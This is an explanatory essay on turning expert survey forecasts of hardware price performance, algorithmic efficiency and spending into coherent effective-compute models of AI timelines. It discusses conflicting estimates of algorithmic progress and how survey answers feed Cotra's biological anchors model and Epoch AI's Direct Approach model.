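# Turning Expert Estimates of Hardware and Algorithmic Progress into Coherent Models of AI Development

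## Hardware progress, algorithmic progress and what makes a model coherent

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) often start from two trends. Computer hardware gets cheaper, so a given sum buys more computation each year, and researchers find better methods, so building a system of a given quality takes less computation. Several organisations survey AI researchers and experienced forecasters about both trends, usually in separate questions and sometimes with separate respondents. A planner may therefore have a hardware rate from one expert and an algorithmic rate from another, and want to know how much later some level of AI would arrive if either rate slowed. Neither expert has answered that question, so the planner needs a model, which here means a set of explicit assumptions about how the rates combine and what else changes when one of them does.

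In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report drafted largely by language models and revised by staff, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) argue that decision-makers underuse forecasts partly because a bare probability does not show whether a given decision would change it. They recommend asking conditional questions, such as how a timeline would change under a different level of investment. Brundage (2015) had already called for explicit models in *Modeling Progress in AI*.

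### From dollars to effective compute

*Compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run an AI system, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) describe the path from money to a trained system in two steps. An investment of $i$ dollars buys $b = f_h(i)$ operations, where $f_h$ is the price performance of hardware. Those operations produce a system with performance $p = f_a(b)$, where $f_a$ is algorithmic efficiency, so $p = f_a(f_h(i))$.

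Hardware progress is growth in the number of operations a dollar buys. It differs from growth in the world's total stock of computing, which can rise just because companies buy more chips. Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the number of operations needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Spending is the amount of money used to buy operations.

Effective compute folds all of these into one number. METR (2025), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, defines the gain between an older and a newer system as the factor by which developers would have had to increase compute to match the newer one with the older algorithms. If the newer system used twice the compute, and its algorithms needed half as much compute for the same performance, the gain is fourfold. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) was an early use of the idea, and put hardware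 gains, larger budgets and better algorithms on a single graph. As a formula:

$$\text{effective compute} = \text{spending} \times \text{FLOP per dollar} \times \text{algorithmic efficiency}$$

Multiplying the first two factors gives physical compute. Algorithmic efficiency is a ratio, set to 1 in a base year the modeller chooses, so a figure for effective compute cannot be interpreted without knowing the base year.

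Because the factors multiply, their logarithms add, and so do their growth rates once everybody expresses them in orders of magnitude (OOM, factors of ten) per year. Suppose one expert expects hardware price performance to double every two and a half years, which is 0.12 OOM a year. Another expects the compute needed for fixed performance to halve every year, which is 0.30, and a third expects spending to double every year, also 0.30. The sum is 0.72 OOM a year, or a factor of about 5.2. If some target lies 3.6 OOM away (roughly a 4,000-fold increase), effective compute gets there in five years. All these numbers are invented, but the planner's question now has an answer of sorts:

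| Assumption | Growth, OOM a year | Years to gain 3.6 OOM |
|---|---|---|
| All three rates as forecast | 0.72 | 5.0 |
| Hardware progress at half its rate | 0.66 | 5.5 |
| Algorithmic progress at half its rate | 0.57 | 6.3 |
| Hardware progress stops | 0.60 | 6.0 |
| Algorithmic progress stops | 0.42 | 8.6 |

Published rates for hardware and algorithmic progress can be further apart than this. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites about 1.3x a year for hardware and 3x for algorithms, or 0.11 and 0.48 orders of magnitude, though neither figure is settled.

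The formula roughly fits at least one real case. Pilz and colleagues report that the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, a factor of more than 200. They also cite a doubling of price performance about every two years and a halving of the compute needed for that accuracy every nine months. Over four years, those rates give factors of 4 and about 40, which multiply to about 160. That is the right order of magnitude, though the figures come from different studies and the closeness may be partly luck.

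The formula also works in reverse. *The Price of Progress* (2025) took the fall in the price of using open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download), divided it by the fall in hardware prices, and attributed the remaining 3x a year to algorithms. With this method, overestimating the fall in hardware prices by some factor means underestimating algorithmic progress by the same factor, and vice versa.

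The formula treats algorithmic efficiency as a multiplier that is the same for every compute budget, whereas Pilz and colleagues write it as a function of the budget. A new method that improves efficiency only in very large training runs violates the formula's assumption. *GATE* (Epoch AI, 2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses effective compute and lists this assumption among its limitations.

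The other simplification concerns time. The formula fits a single training run bought at today's prices. For the whole stock of effective compute $C$, Epoch AI uses (with the letter for algorithmic efficiency changed to $A$)

$$\frac{dC}{dt} = C\,\frac{dA/dt}{A} - \delta C + I H A$$

where $\delta$ is the share of computing hardware lost each year to wear and obsolescence (around 30%), $I$ is the rate of investment in new hardware and $H$ the operations per year that a dollar of it can perform. Better algorithms raise the value of every chip already installed, while better hardware enters only through new purchases. So when algorithmic progress stalls, the first term drops to zero at once for the entire stock. When hardware progress stalls, this year's chips are merely no better than last year's, and the effect builds up as old ones wear out.

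### Four kinds of survey question

Surveys rarely ask for a growth rate in OOM a year. Their questions come in four forms:

- A level at a date. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 (XPT), the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the lowest price of a billion operations per second by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050, as Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, recounts.
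- A growth rate. METR asked how probable it is that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute grows by as large a factor as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024.
- A counterfactual. In AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), researchers estimated how much less AI progress they would have expected had hardware costs fallen 5-fold instead of 20-fold, or had there been half as much progress in algorithms.
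- A choice between described scenarios. The Forecasting Research Institute asked members of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel what share of panellists will, at the end of 2030, pick "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" progress as the best match.

Only some of the experts' answers can go straight into the formula. Estimates of a level at two dates give a rate, which is the difference between their logarithms divided by the number of years between them. A counterfactual answer gives a sensitivity (how much an input mattered in the past) but doesn't forecast that input. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) asked 2,778 researchers nearly the same questions, so a large number of answers is available.

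The scenario question is the most awkward one. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) points out that respondents forecast what share of panellists will choose each scenario, but the institute reported this share as the scenario's probability. The objection seems right, because a respondent who is certain that the panel will split 60 to 40 between slow and moderate progress enters the same numbers as one who expects a unanimous panel and gives slow progress a 60% chance. Even if the share is read as a probability, the answer contains no separate rate for hardware or algorithms.

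### Three demands of coherence

A model built from expert estimates is coherent if its arithmetic, probabilities and causal assumptions contain no contradictions. A coherent model can still be badly wrong about the future, but without coherence a planner cannot get a single answer from the model.

For a model's arithmetic to be coherent, its inputs must above all share units and base years. One XPT question was about the factor by which training efficiency would have improved over AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. In a companion analysis, Hadshar quotes a team that extended the past trend and arrived at a factor of 382 by 2024 and 9,768 by 2030. The gain between those two dates is about 26-fold (9,768 divided by 382), or 0.23 OOM a year. Treating 9,768 as the improvement after 2024 and multiplying it by hardware growth counted from 2024 would overstate effective compute by a factor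 of 382.

Units cause equally large errors. The hardware question in the XPT concerned the price of a speed, operations per second, and the formula takes operations per dollar. The conversion depends on how long a chip stays in use. Epoch AI, in an interactive forecasting model from 2023, sets a chip's working life at $1.2/(r + 0.1)$ years, where $r$ is the yearly growth in chip speed. With 30% growth a chip lasts three years, and with none it lasts twelve, since nobody has a reason to replace it. The same chip at the same price therefore delivers four times as many operations per dollar when hardware stops improving! (The rule leaves out electricity, which would shrink the difference.)

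"Three times faster" is also easy to misread. In METR's question, a 3X acceleration means that the growth rate, measured in orders of magnitude (OOM) per year, triples. With the invented figures above, growth would rise from 0.72 to 2.16 OOM a year, so the yearly factor would rise from 5.2 to about 145. A reader who tripled the yearly factor instead would get about 16. METR saw signs in the written rationales that some participants had understood the concepts differently.

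A coherent forecast cannot make an event less likely by a later deadline than by an earlier one. In a survey at the end of the XPT, the median superforecaster (a forecaster with an outstanding record on earlier questions) gave a 3.75% chance of transformative AI by 2070, defined as a year in which world output exceeds its previous annual peak by more than 15%. Hadshar reports that the superforecasters' median for the same growth by 2100 was 3%. The experts' median fell further, from 16% by 2070 to 10% by 2100. If the same people answered both questions, some of them must have contradicted themselves, because the median for 2100 could not be lower if everyone's answers were consistent.

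AI Impacts deleted individual answers whose probabilities fell as the horizon lengthened, because it judged that the respondent had misread the question. An inconsistency between the answers of different groups does not show such a mistake. In the 2022 AI Impacts survey, the median probability of human extinction or similar disempowerment from AI advances was 5%, while the median for the same outcome from a failure to control AI, a narrower event, was 10%. AI Impacts put each question to a random subset of respondents, and notes that logic therefore does not require the two medians to agree. A modeller who wants both events in one model still has to change at least one of the numbers.

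The table of delays above violates the demand about causes. In it, half-speed hardware delays the planner's target by about half a year, assuming algorithms still improve by 0.30 OOM a year. But researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, and as Brundage observed, better hardware lets them run more experiments in a given time. If slower hardware also reduced algorithmic progress from 0.30 to 0.25 OOM a year (again an invented figure), the target would take 5.9 years to reach, and the delay would roughly double.

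Higher spending may offset slower hardware progress. One XPT team, in a rationale that Hadshar quotes, expected the cost of the largest AI experiments to level off after 2030 because cheaper compute and better algorithms would offset their growing size. That spending forecast depends on continued hardware progress, so a planner who assumes hardware progress stops would need another reason to keep it. In the invented example, developers who raised their spending growth from 0.30 to 0.36 OOM a year would completely cancel the effect of half-speed hardware.

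### What the answers leave out

Even a full set of careful answers in the same units lacks three things that a model of AI development needs. One is information about how the inputs depend on each other. One expert's range for hardware and another's for algorithms do not show whether fast progress in the two tends to occur together. A modeller needs a joint distribution, which gives probabilities for combinations of values. If each rate has a standard deviation of 0.1 OOM a year, their sum has a standard deviation of 0.14 when the two are independent, 0.2 when they are perfectly correlated, and zero when they offset each other exactly.

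A coherent model also needs an estimate of how much effective compute a given capability takes. Epoch AI's interactive model counts transformative AI as achievable in the first year that the product of spending, FLOP per dollar and algorithmic efficiency exceeds a requirement $T$. The XPT collected no forecasts of such a requirement, and it cannot be calculated from growth rates alone. Pilz and colleagues distinguish performance, a hard metric such as a language model's error in predicting text, from capabilities, the real problems a system can solve. They caution that capabilities may emerge abruptly while performance improves smoothly.

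AI also affects the pace of research itself. In GATE, investment in research drives both hardware and algorithmic efficiency, and AI raises the economic output that funds this investment, so neither rate is a fixed number that an expert could have supplied. METR's pilot is one of the few surveys to address this effect directly. Its eight experts gave a median 20% chance of the threefold acceleration by 2029, and its ten superforecasters gave 8%. Conditional on AI systems outperforming human researchers at open-ended, month-long research projects, the medians were 20.5% and 18%, respectively. Both groups were tiny, and METR calls the results only suggestive. Most surveys set no such condition, so if an expert expects algorithms to improve by 0.3 OOM a year until 2040, the modeller cannot tell whether that figure includes research done by AI systems.

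## Why neither rate of progress has a single value

If one expert estimates algorithmic progress at 3x a year and another at 6x, they may disagree about the facts, or they may agree on the facts but have measured different things. This can happen because "the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance" doesn't specify the kind of performance, the level, or the size of the budget. Published estimates range from about 1.6x to 60x a year. Estimates of hardware progress are much closer together, but only when they all refer to the price of a chip.

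### Whose dollar, and which operations

The simplest measure of hardware progress is how fast the number of operations a chip can perform, divided by its retail price, grows over time. The hardware rate of 1.3x a year quoted earlier compounds to a factor of 14 in ten years. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measures hardware progress by Moore's law (the old observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years), which gives a factor of 32 over the same period.

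Large buyers seldom pay the retail price. They negotiate discounts, rent chips by the hour or design their own, and because most of these contracts are confidential, outsiders have no good record of how the prices they pay change over time. Changes in these discounts affect the growth rate as well as the price level. If a cloud company's discount went from 10% to 40% over five years (invented figures), its price per operation would fall by an extra third, adding 0.035 OOM a year to a hardware rate of 0.11 OOM a year. In a shortage, the discount might shrink, which would lower the rate.

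Experts may also count different operations. Much of the speed of machine learning chips comes from arithmetic with shorter numbers, and moving from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers commonly doubles the operations per second on the same chip. An expert who includes one such doubling in a five-year forecast adds 0.06 OOM a year, more than half the usual hardware rate, compared with one who sticks to a single number format. These gains can't continue indefinitely because numbers can only be shortened so far.

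The largest computing clusters grow fastest of all, mainly because companies buy more chips. Gundlach and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that the training compute of frontier models (the most capable of their time) grows 4–5x a year, or 0.6 to 0.7 OOM. Cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 1.3, and bigger budgets, longer training runs and better use of the chips account for the remaining factor of three to four. An expert thinking of data centres could therefore answer "5x a year" to a question about hardware. A modeller who used that answer in the effective-compute formula alongside a separate rate for spending would count the spending twice.

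### Holding performance fixed

To measure an algorithmic rate, researchers choose a benchmark and a score, find the system that first reached that score, estimate how much compute its training took, and look for later systems that got there with less. In 2013 Grace compared progress in six fields, including chess programs and factoring, and found that gains from algorithms were about 50 to 100 percent as large as those from hardware. Hernandez and Brown's 2020 study of algorithmic efficiency used the accuracy of AlexNet as its score. The compute needed to match it fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or 1.7x a year.

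AlexNet's accuracy is an arbitrary threshold, however. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) tried other accuracy levels for image classifiers, and *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* points out that the time it took for the required compute to halve could differ tenfold between levels. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore fitted one statistical model to all levels at once. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* gives their average rate as 0.4 OOM a year (2.5x), with an 80% interval from 0.24 to 0.78. Fitting such a model avoids choosing a threshold but requires a lot of data and an assumed formula for how performance rises with compute.

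The measured rate of progress also depends on the metric. Language models got steadily better at predicting text, while the length of text they could take in at once grew slowly until around 2022, then rose sharply after researchers introduced FlashAttention, a more efficient way of computing a central step in these models.

The figure of 3x a year, which many forecasts use, comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). From more than 200 evaluations on two standard text collections, they estimated that the compute needed for a given quality of text prediction halved about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023. That is equivalent to progress of 2.8x a year, and their 95% interval of 5 to 14 months corresponds to a range of 1.8x to 5.3x.

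*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) cites two other figures alongside this one: a guess of about 4x a year by Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, and the 3x from *The Price of Progress*. The agreement between the three numbers may be partly coincidence, because the first is about training for text prediction, the second is a guess, and the third comes from the prices of using models.

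The 2024 estimate also has a statistical problem. It assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms at any given date, although some plainly have better ones. Whitfill (2025) argued that the true growth might be as much as nine times slower. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho calls this argument a potentially devastating rebuttal of his own paper.

### Frontier progress and catching up

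Two estimates from December 2025 are much higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability score per model. They then assumed that a model's score $S$ depends on its training compute $F$ as

$$S = k \ln F + b$$

where $k$ is the benefit of more compute and $b$ the quality of the algorithms and data. To find $k$, they compared large and small models within a family, since all members of a family share one training recipe. With $k$ known, each frontier model's score and compute give its $b$. On average $k$ was 0.168 and $b$ rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed score fell by a factor of $e^{0.297/0.168}$, about 6, each year.

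The weakest part of the estimate is $k$, which is based on twelve models from three generations of Meta's LLaMA. Using the $k$ of LLaMA 2 alone gives a rate of 4x, while using that of LLaMA 3.1 gives 20x. Ho and colleagues (2025) report a range from 1x (no progress) to 50x when they include statistical uncertainty. Their central figure was 9x when they tracked the models with the best algorithms at each date instead of the most capable models.

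*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), instead measures how fast the compute needed to reproduce a capability falls after some developer first reaches it. The analysis uses an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each of several index levels, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. The median slope for 2023–2025 is 16x a year, and a weighted average is about 60x.

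Catching up may well be faster than advancing the frontier, because a later developer knows that the goal is reachable and can train a small model on the output of a large one (*distillation*). MIRI also includes gains from post-training, the further training that teaches a model to follow instructions or reason at length, whereas the 2024 estimate covers only the initial training on text. One expert could therefore estimate 6x and another 20x without disagreeing, because they are measuring different things. A planner needs the frontier rate to estimate when a capability will first appear, and the catch-up rate to estimate how soon smaller developers can copy it.

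MIRI's numbers are fragile, though. The method yields about 30,000x a year at an index level of 45 but only 2.1x at 50, where it relies on just two models. In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher and co-author of the *Rosetta Stone* paper, called a method with such scattered results unreliable. He added that developers increasingly tune models to benchmarks, and that reasoning models use more compute when they answer, so training compute no longer reflects all the compute they use. He had first attributed the high rate to two unusually inefficient models, but withdrew that objection when the post's author removed them and still got 16x and 44x.

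One comparison in the post makes a high rate more believable. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, outperformed it with roughly a tenth of the training compute, a pace of about 40x a year, although it writes far longer answers. Shah agreed that 3x is too low for catching up. The post's author expects 20x over the following year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x. Ho's best guess for overall progress, including post-training, is 10x, with an interval of 2x to 50x.

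### Gains that appear only at large scale

All these estimates share the effective-compute formula's assumption that an algorithmic gain is the same for every compute budget. Ho and colleagues (2025) state this assumption and say they lacked the data to test it. Gundlach and colleagues tested it by retraining small models with old and new methods.

The researchers started with a small modern language model of 3.6 million parameters, replaced one modern component at a time with an older one, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to predict text equally well. Most components improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. Reverting four of them together reduced efficiency by 1.3x, whereas multiplying their separate effects had predicted 3.4x. The researchers combined their results with figures from other studies for changes they had not tested, such as better data, and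 estimated a total gain of about 76x for small training runs of $10^{15}$ FLOP. The 2024 estimate of 3x a year implies 22,000x for the whole period, which leaves a factor of about 290 unexplained.

Most of it seems to lie in a change of architecture. Until 2017 the leading language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which process a text word by word. The Transformer, which replaced them, takes in a whole passage at once. Gundlach and colleagues trained both types at a range of sizes and fitted the loss $L$, a measure of error in predicting text, to the compute $C$:

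$$L_{\text{LSTM}} = 1.9 + 39.7\,C^{-0.067} \qquad L_{\text{Transformer}} = 1.9 + 86.2\,C^{-0.093}$$

The Transformer's error falls faster as compute grows because its exponent is larger. Setting the two losses equal shows that the Transformer's saving over an LSTM grows as $C^{0.28}$, because $1 - 0.067/0.093 = 0.28$. Every tenfold increase in compute nearly doubles the saving. By these fits, a Transformer needs about a seventh of the compute to match an LSTM trained with $10^{16}$ FLOP, and roughly a three-hundredth to match one trained with $10^{22}$ FLOP.

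The direction of the comparison now matters too. An LSTM would need about 3,000 times as much compute to match a *Transformer* trained with $10^{22}$ FLOP. An expert who estimates how much compute the new method saves would therefore differ tenfold from one who estimates how much extra compute the old method needs, even if both use the same two curves.

A second gain that depends on scale comes from changing how compute is divided between a larger model and more training text. Under the 2020 Kaplan rule, a tenfold increase in compute meant a model 5.4 times as large and 1.9 times as much text. Under the later Chinchilla rule, it means a model 2.8 times as large and 3.5 times as much text. The gain from using the Chinchilla rule instead grows with the compute budget.

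Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to the largest budgets of 2023, about $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, and attribute a factor of 352 to the Transformer, 3.7 to the Chinchilla rule and 2.6 to improvements that work equally well at any scale. The product is about 3,360, or 2.1x a year since 2012. The Transformer and the Chinchilla rule, whose benefits depend on scale, make up 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. At $10^{16}$ FLOP the total could be only 20x, less than the 32x that Moore's law gives for hardware over a decade.

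If this is right, the algorithmic rate depends on both the growth of compute and the algorithm chosen for comparison. If each Transformer in a series is trained with more compute than the last but with no new ideas, efficiency rises by about 63% a year (0.21 OOM) relative to LSTMs, but not at all relative to an ordinary Transformer. A planner can use either comparison if the compute requirement for the target capability is stated in terms of the same algorithm. Requirements usually refer to today's methods, in which case a growth rate measured against LSTMs would be too high.

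The planner also has to lower the algorithmic rate when modeling slower compute growth. If compute grew by half as many orders of magnitude (OOM) a year, the 0.21 OOM a year would fall to about 0.1. Ignoring this drop would overstate effective compute by an order of magnitude after ten years. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) works out a similar case using the first version of the paper, which had larger totals. In that case, efficiency doubled about every 7 months for developers whose compute budgets grew with the frontier, and about every 13 months for a developer who stayed at $10^{18}$ FLOP. Even the slower rate came almost entirely from the switch to the Transformer.

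### Doubts about the extrapolation

Ho points out that the experiments stopped at about $10^{18}$ FLOP for Transformers and below $10^{17}$ for LSTMs. The extrapolation to the frontier therefore spans around five orders of magnitude, which magnifies the effect of small errors in the exponents. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the two exponents by a quarter in each direction, keeping the measured loss at $10^{16}$ FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485x to 35,860x.

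The comparison may also be unfair to LSTMs, because researchers spent years learning how to train large Transformers well and hardly anyone has done the same for LSTMs. Better settings might narrow the gap. Two earlier studies, by Hestness and colleagues (2017) and Bansal and colleagues (2022), found little difference in exponents between other architectures, including a mix of LSTM and Transformer, but a 2021 study of speech models found a steeper curve for Transformers.

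Better data is a rival explanation for the fast measured rates. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that developers moved from raw web text to heavily processed and often synthetic text aimed at the tasks they care about. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this by training models with each year's public recipe on each year's public text collection, from 2019 to 2025. With $10^{19}$ FLOP, better text gave a 12x gain and better recipes 3.7x, and the joint gain was 1.57x a year. One would expect such a low figure for small models if many gains need scale, but the experiment also left out synthetic data and used fairly easy benchmarks. Patel and Han suspect that careful selection of text helps large models less.

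Other evidence suggests that Gundlach and colleagues understate the role of scale. They count *mixture-of-experts* models, which activate only part of the network for each word, as a fixed gain of 2x. Forethought cites two studies in which this gain grows with compute. One estimates it at 7x for $10^{22}$ FLOP, and the other at 20x for only $10^{20}$ FLOP. A University of Chicago team reports in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, based on its own review and small tests, that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate.

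The growing advantage of Transformers over LSTMs is well supported within the range of the experiments, but the 3,360x figure is a rough extrapolation. Neither result establishes how post-training behaves. Ho observes that capabilities improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

### The same ten years at 3x and at 6x

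Ten years of algorithmic progress at 3x a year add up to $10 \times \log_{10} 3 = 4.8$ OOM, and at 6x a year they add up to 7.8 OOM. The difference of 3 OOM, a factor of about 1,000, is larger than the 1.1 OOM that ten years of hardware progress contribute at 1.3x a year. With hardware included and spending constant, a forecaster who uses 6x predicts that it will take 6.6 years to reach the level that a forecaster who uses 3x expects after ten. The table extends each published rate in the same way.

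| Estimate | Performance held fixed | Growth a year | OOM in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Easy benchmarks, small models | 1.57x | 2.0 |
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet's accuracy | 1.7x | 2.3 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Text prediction, growing budgets | 2.1x | 3.2 |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image classification, all levels | 2.5x | 4.0 |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Text prediction | 2.8x | 4.5 |
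| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Combined capability score | 6x | 7.8 |
| MIRI | Index level, catching up | 16–60x | 12–18 |

The last row is implausible as a ten-year forecast, and MIRI's author looks only one year ahead. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model from September 2025, took an estimated $3.8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to train. Ten years at 60x a year would cut this to about six million operations, which a laptop performs in far less than a millisecond. A catch-up rate describes how quickly the first, wasteful way of reaching a level gives way to ones that need less compute, and eventually little waste is left to remove.

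### What a question has to specify

A usable question about hardware specifies the buyer, the number format and the base year for prices, and separates the price of a chip from the size of a cluster. An example is "In 2031, how many 16-bit operations per second will a buyer of 10,000 chips get for one dollar, in 2026 prices?" Converting the answer to total operations per dollar requires the chip's working life and the share of its top speed that training achieves.

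A question about algorithms has to specify more: the benchmark and score, the starting year, the older reference algorithm, and whether the expert should consider the frontier developer or one that is catching up. It should also specify whether better data, post-training, distillation from larger models and extra computation when the model answers count as algorithmic progress. The tournament's question about training efficiency on ImageNet did specify a benchmark, but it was for images.

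A survey should also fix the compute budget, preferably at two values. It could ask: "Take a model trained with the best methods of 2026 and $10^{24}$ FLOP. How many times less compute will a frontier developer need in 2031 to match its score?" and repeat the question for $10^{26}$ FLOP. Suppose an expert answers 10x and 40x. The difference is 0.6 OOM over two orders of magnitude of compute, so the gain grows by 0.3 OOM for each tenfold increase in the budget. A modeller can use that slope to lower the algorithmic gain when compute grows more slowly. If an expert gives the same answer twice, they believe the gain does not depend on scale, and the simple multiplication is consistent with their view.

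## Putting survey forecasts into two existing models

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute entered answers from its 2022 tournament (the XPT) into two models that estimate when transformative AI might arrive. These were Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors model, published in 2020 at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and Epoch AI's Direct Approach model, released in May 2023. Hadshar, who wrote up both exercises with the institute, found that the superforecasters' answers made the median arrival date about 40 years later in Cotra's model and 29 years later in Epoch AI's. The tournament had 169 participants, but only 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each of the questions that Cotra's model could use.

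In both models, transformative AI means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Cotra's model and Epoch AI's both date its arrival to the first year in which effective compute exceeds a requirement. The models differ mainly in how they estimate that requirement.

### Brains, genomes and scaling laws

Cotra started by guessing that a system able to do most of what people do might need about as much computation as a human brain. She then estimated how much compute training such a system would take with 2020 algorithms. The estimate depends heavily on what the training is compared to, so she used six comparisons, or *anchors*, and gave each a weight.

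The lifetime anchor is the computation a brain performs during a human life, and the evolution anchor is the computation of all animal brains over evolutionary history. The genome anchor bases the number of parameters on the amount of information in the human genome. The other three anchors assume a network that uses about as much computation as a brain. They differ in their *horizon*, which is how long the system acts before it gets feedback on its performance. The short horizon is up to about 15 minutes, the medium up to about 12 days and the long up to about 32 years.

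| Anchor | Weight | Median FLOP with 2020 algorithms | Requirement halves every | Most that algorithms can save |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | $10^{28}$ | 3.5 years | 2 OOM |
| Short horizon | 20% | $10^{31}$ | 3 years | 2 OOM |
| Genome | 10% | $3 \times 10^{33}$ | 3 years | 3 OOM |
| Medium horizon | 30% | $3 \times 10^{34}$ | 2 years | 3 OOM |
| Long horizon | 15% | $10^{38}$ | 2 years | 4 OOM |
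| Evolution | 10% | $10^{41}$ | 2 years | 5 OOM |

The remaining 10% is the chance that none of these routes works. The medians span thirteen orders of magnitude, but the extremes largely offset each other. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that the model's estimates barely change if one keeps only the human-brain route with a horizon of hours to days.

For each year, the model lowers every compute requirement by the algorithmic gains to date. It then multiplies operations per dollar by the most anyone would spend on one training run to get the compute available. The share of the requirement distribution below that amount is the probability that somebody could train a transformative system.

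The model limits all three trends. Algorithmic savings can't exceed the maximum in the table's last column, and spending on one run can't exceed 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy, which Cotra assumed would grow by 3% a year. According to *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, algorithms in the model stop improving after about 45 years and compute stops getting cheaper after about 50. From then on, available compute grows only as fast as GDP.

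Epoch AI gets its requirement from a *scaling law*, a fitted formula for how a language model's error $L$ falls as the number of parameters $N$ and the amount of training text $D$ grow:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

As a model's error falls, a judge has to read more text to tell its writing from a human expert's. Epoch AI chose scientific papers as the test because it thinks a system whose papers pass for real ones would probably be transformative. Its 80% interval for the length of text that has to pass is 2,000 to 222,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). After polling its own staff, Epoch AI estimated that human judges need about 53 times as much text as an ideal statistical judge, a factor it calls perhaps its most subjective parameter. The scaling law then gives the compute needed to reach a low enough error. Epoch AI treats the result as an upper bound, since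 someone may find a method that takes less compute than imitating human text, and shifts the distribution downwards to allow for that.

The rest of the model is a simulation in which each run draws a requirement, growth rates and ceilings at random. The probability of transformative AI by a given year is the share of runs in which effective compute has passed the requirement. The ceiling on algorithmic gains has a median of about 5 OOM above the 2023 level, so most runs allow more algorithmic progress than Cotra's most heavily weighted anchors do.

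### From dated forecasts to yearly rates

Three XPT questions resembled inputs to these models. Question 46 was about how much developers will spend on compute in the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. Question 47 covered the price of a billion operations per second, and question 48 covered training efficiency on ImageNet.

The institute turned pairs of dated medians into doubling times. If the median forecast is $v_1$ for year $t_1$ and $v_2$ for year $t_2$, the doubling time is

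$$T = (t_2 - t_1)\,\frac{\log 2}{\log (v_2/v_1)}$$

For price and spending, the institute used the medians for 2024 and 2050 and ignored those for 2030, so any bend in the forecasters' curves disappeared. For algorithms it had only 2024 and 2030. The results look like this beside Cotra's inputs, some of which she had updated in 2022:

| Input | Superforecasters | Cotra |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per dollar at the start | $7 \times 10^{17}$ (2024) | $3.8 \times 10^{18}$ (2025) |
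| Price of compute halves every | 4.1 years | 2.5 years |
| Cost of the largest run at the start, in dollars | 35 million (2024) | 1 billion (2025) |
| Spending on the largest run doubles every | 8.4 years | 2.5 years |
| Compute requirement halves every | 1.6 years | 2 to 3.5 years |

The superforecasters expected slower growth in hardware and spending than Cotra did, and faster growth in algorithms. Hadshar does not report the combined rates, but they can be calculated from the doubling times. A doubling time of $T$ years is a yearly growth factor of $2^{1/T}$, so the superforecasters' three rates multiply to $1.18 \times 1.09 \times 1.54$, or about 2.0x a year. Cotra's multiply to between 2.1x and 2.5x a year, depending on the anchor.

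By that measure the two sets of forecasts nearly agree, but their starting levels differ. Cotra's operations per dollar are 5.4 times the superforecasters' figure and her largest run costs 29 times as much, so her model starts with about 155 times as much compute. At 2.0x a year, growth would close that gap in a little over seven years. Slower growth would add a few more years, but these totals give no reason to expect a delay of forty years.

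### Why spending growth outweighs algorithms

The delay comes from the ceiling on algorithmic gains, which supply most of the growth the superforecasters predict. At their rate of 0.19 OOM a year, algorithms reach the 3 OOM limit that Cotra sets for the medium horizon in 16 years. After that, the yearly factor of 1.54 drops out, and compute grows by only $1.18 \times 1.09$, or 1.29x a year. With Cotra's inputs, it grows by 1.74x a year even without algorithmic gains.

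The table below shows how much each input matters for the medium-horizon anchor, which requires $3 \times 10^{31}$ FLOP once algorithms have saved all they can. It gives the year in which the largest run reaches that requirement. These are rough calculations, not published results, and they assume steady growth that stops suddenly at the ceiling, whereas Cotra's curves flatten gradually.

| Inputs | Year |
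|---|---|
| All of Cotra's | 2041 |
| All of the superforecasters' | 2080 |
| Superforecasters', with Cotra's spending growth | 2055 |
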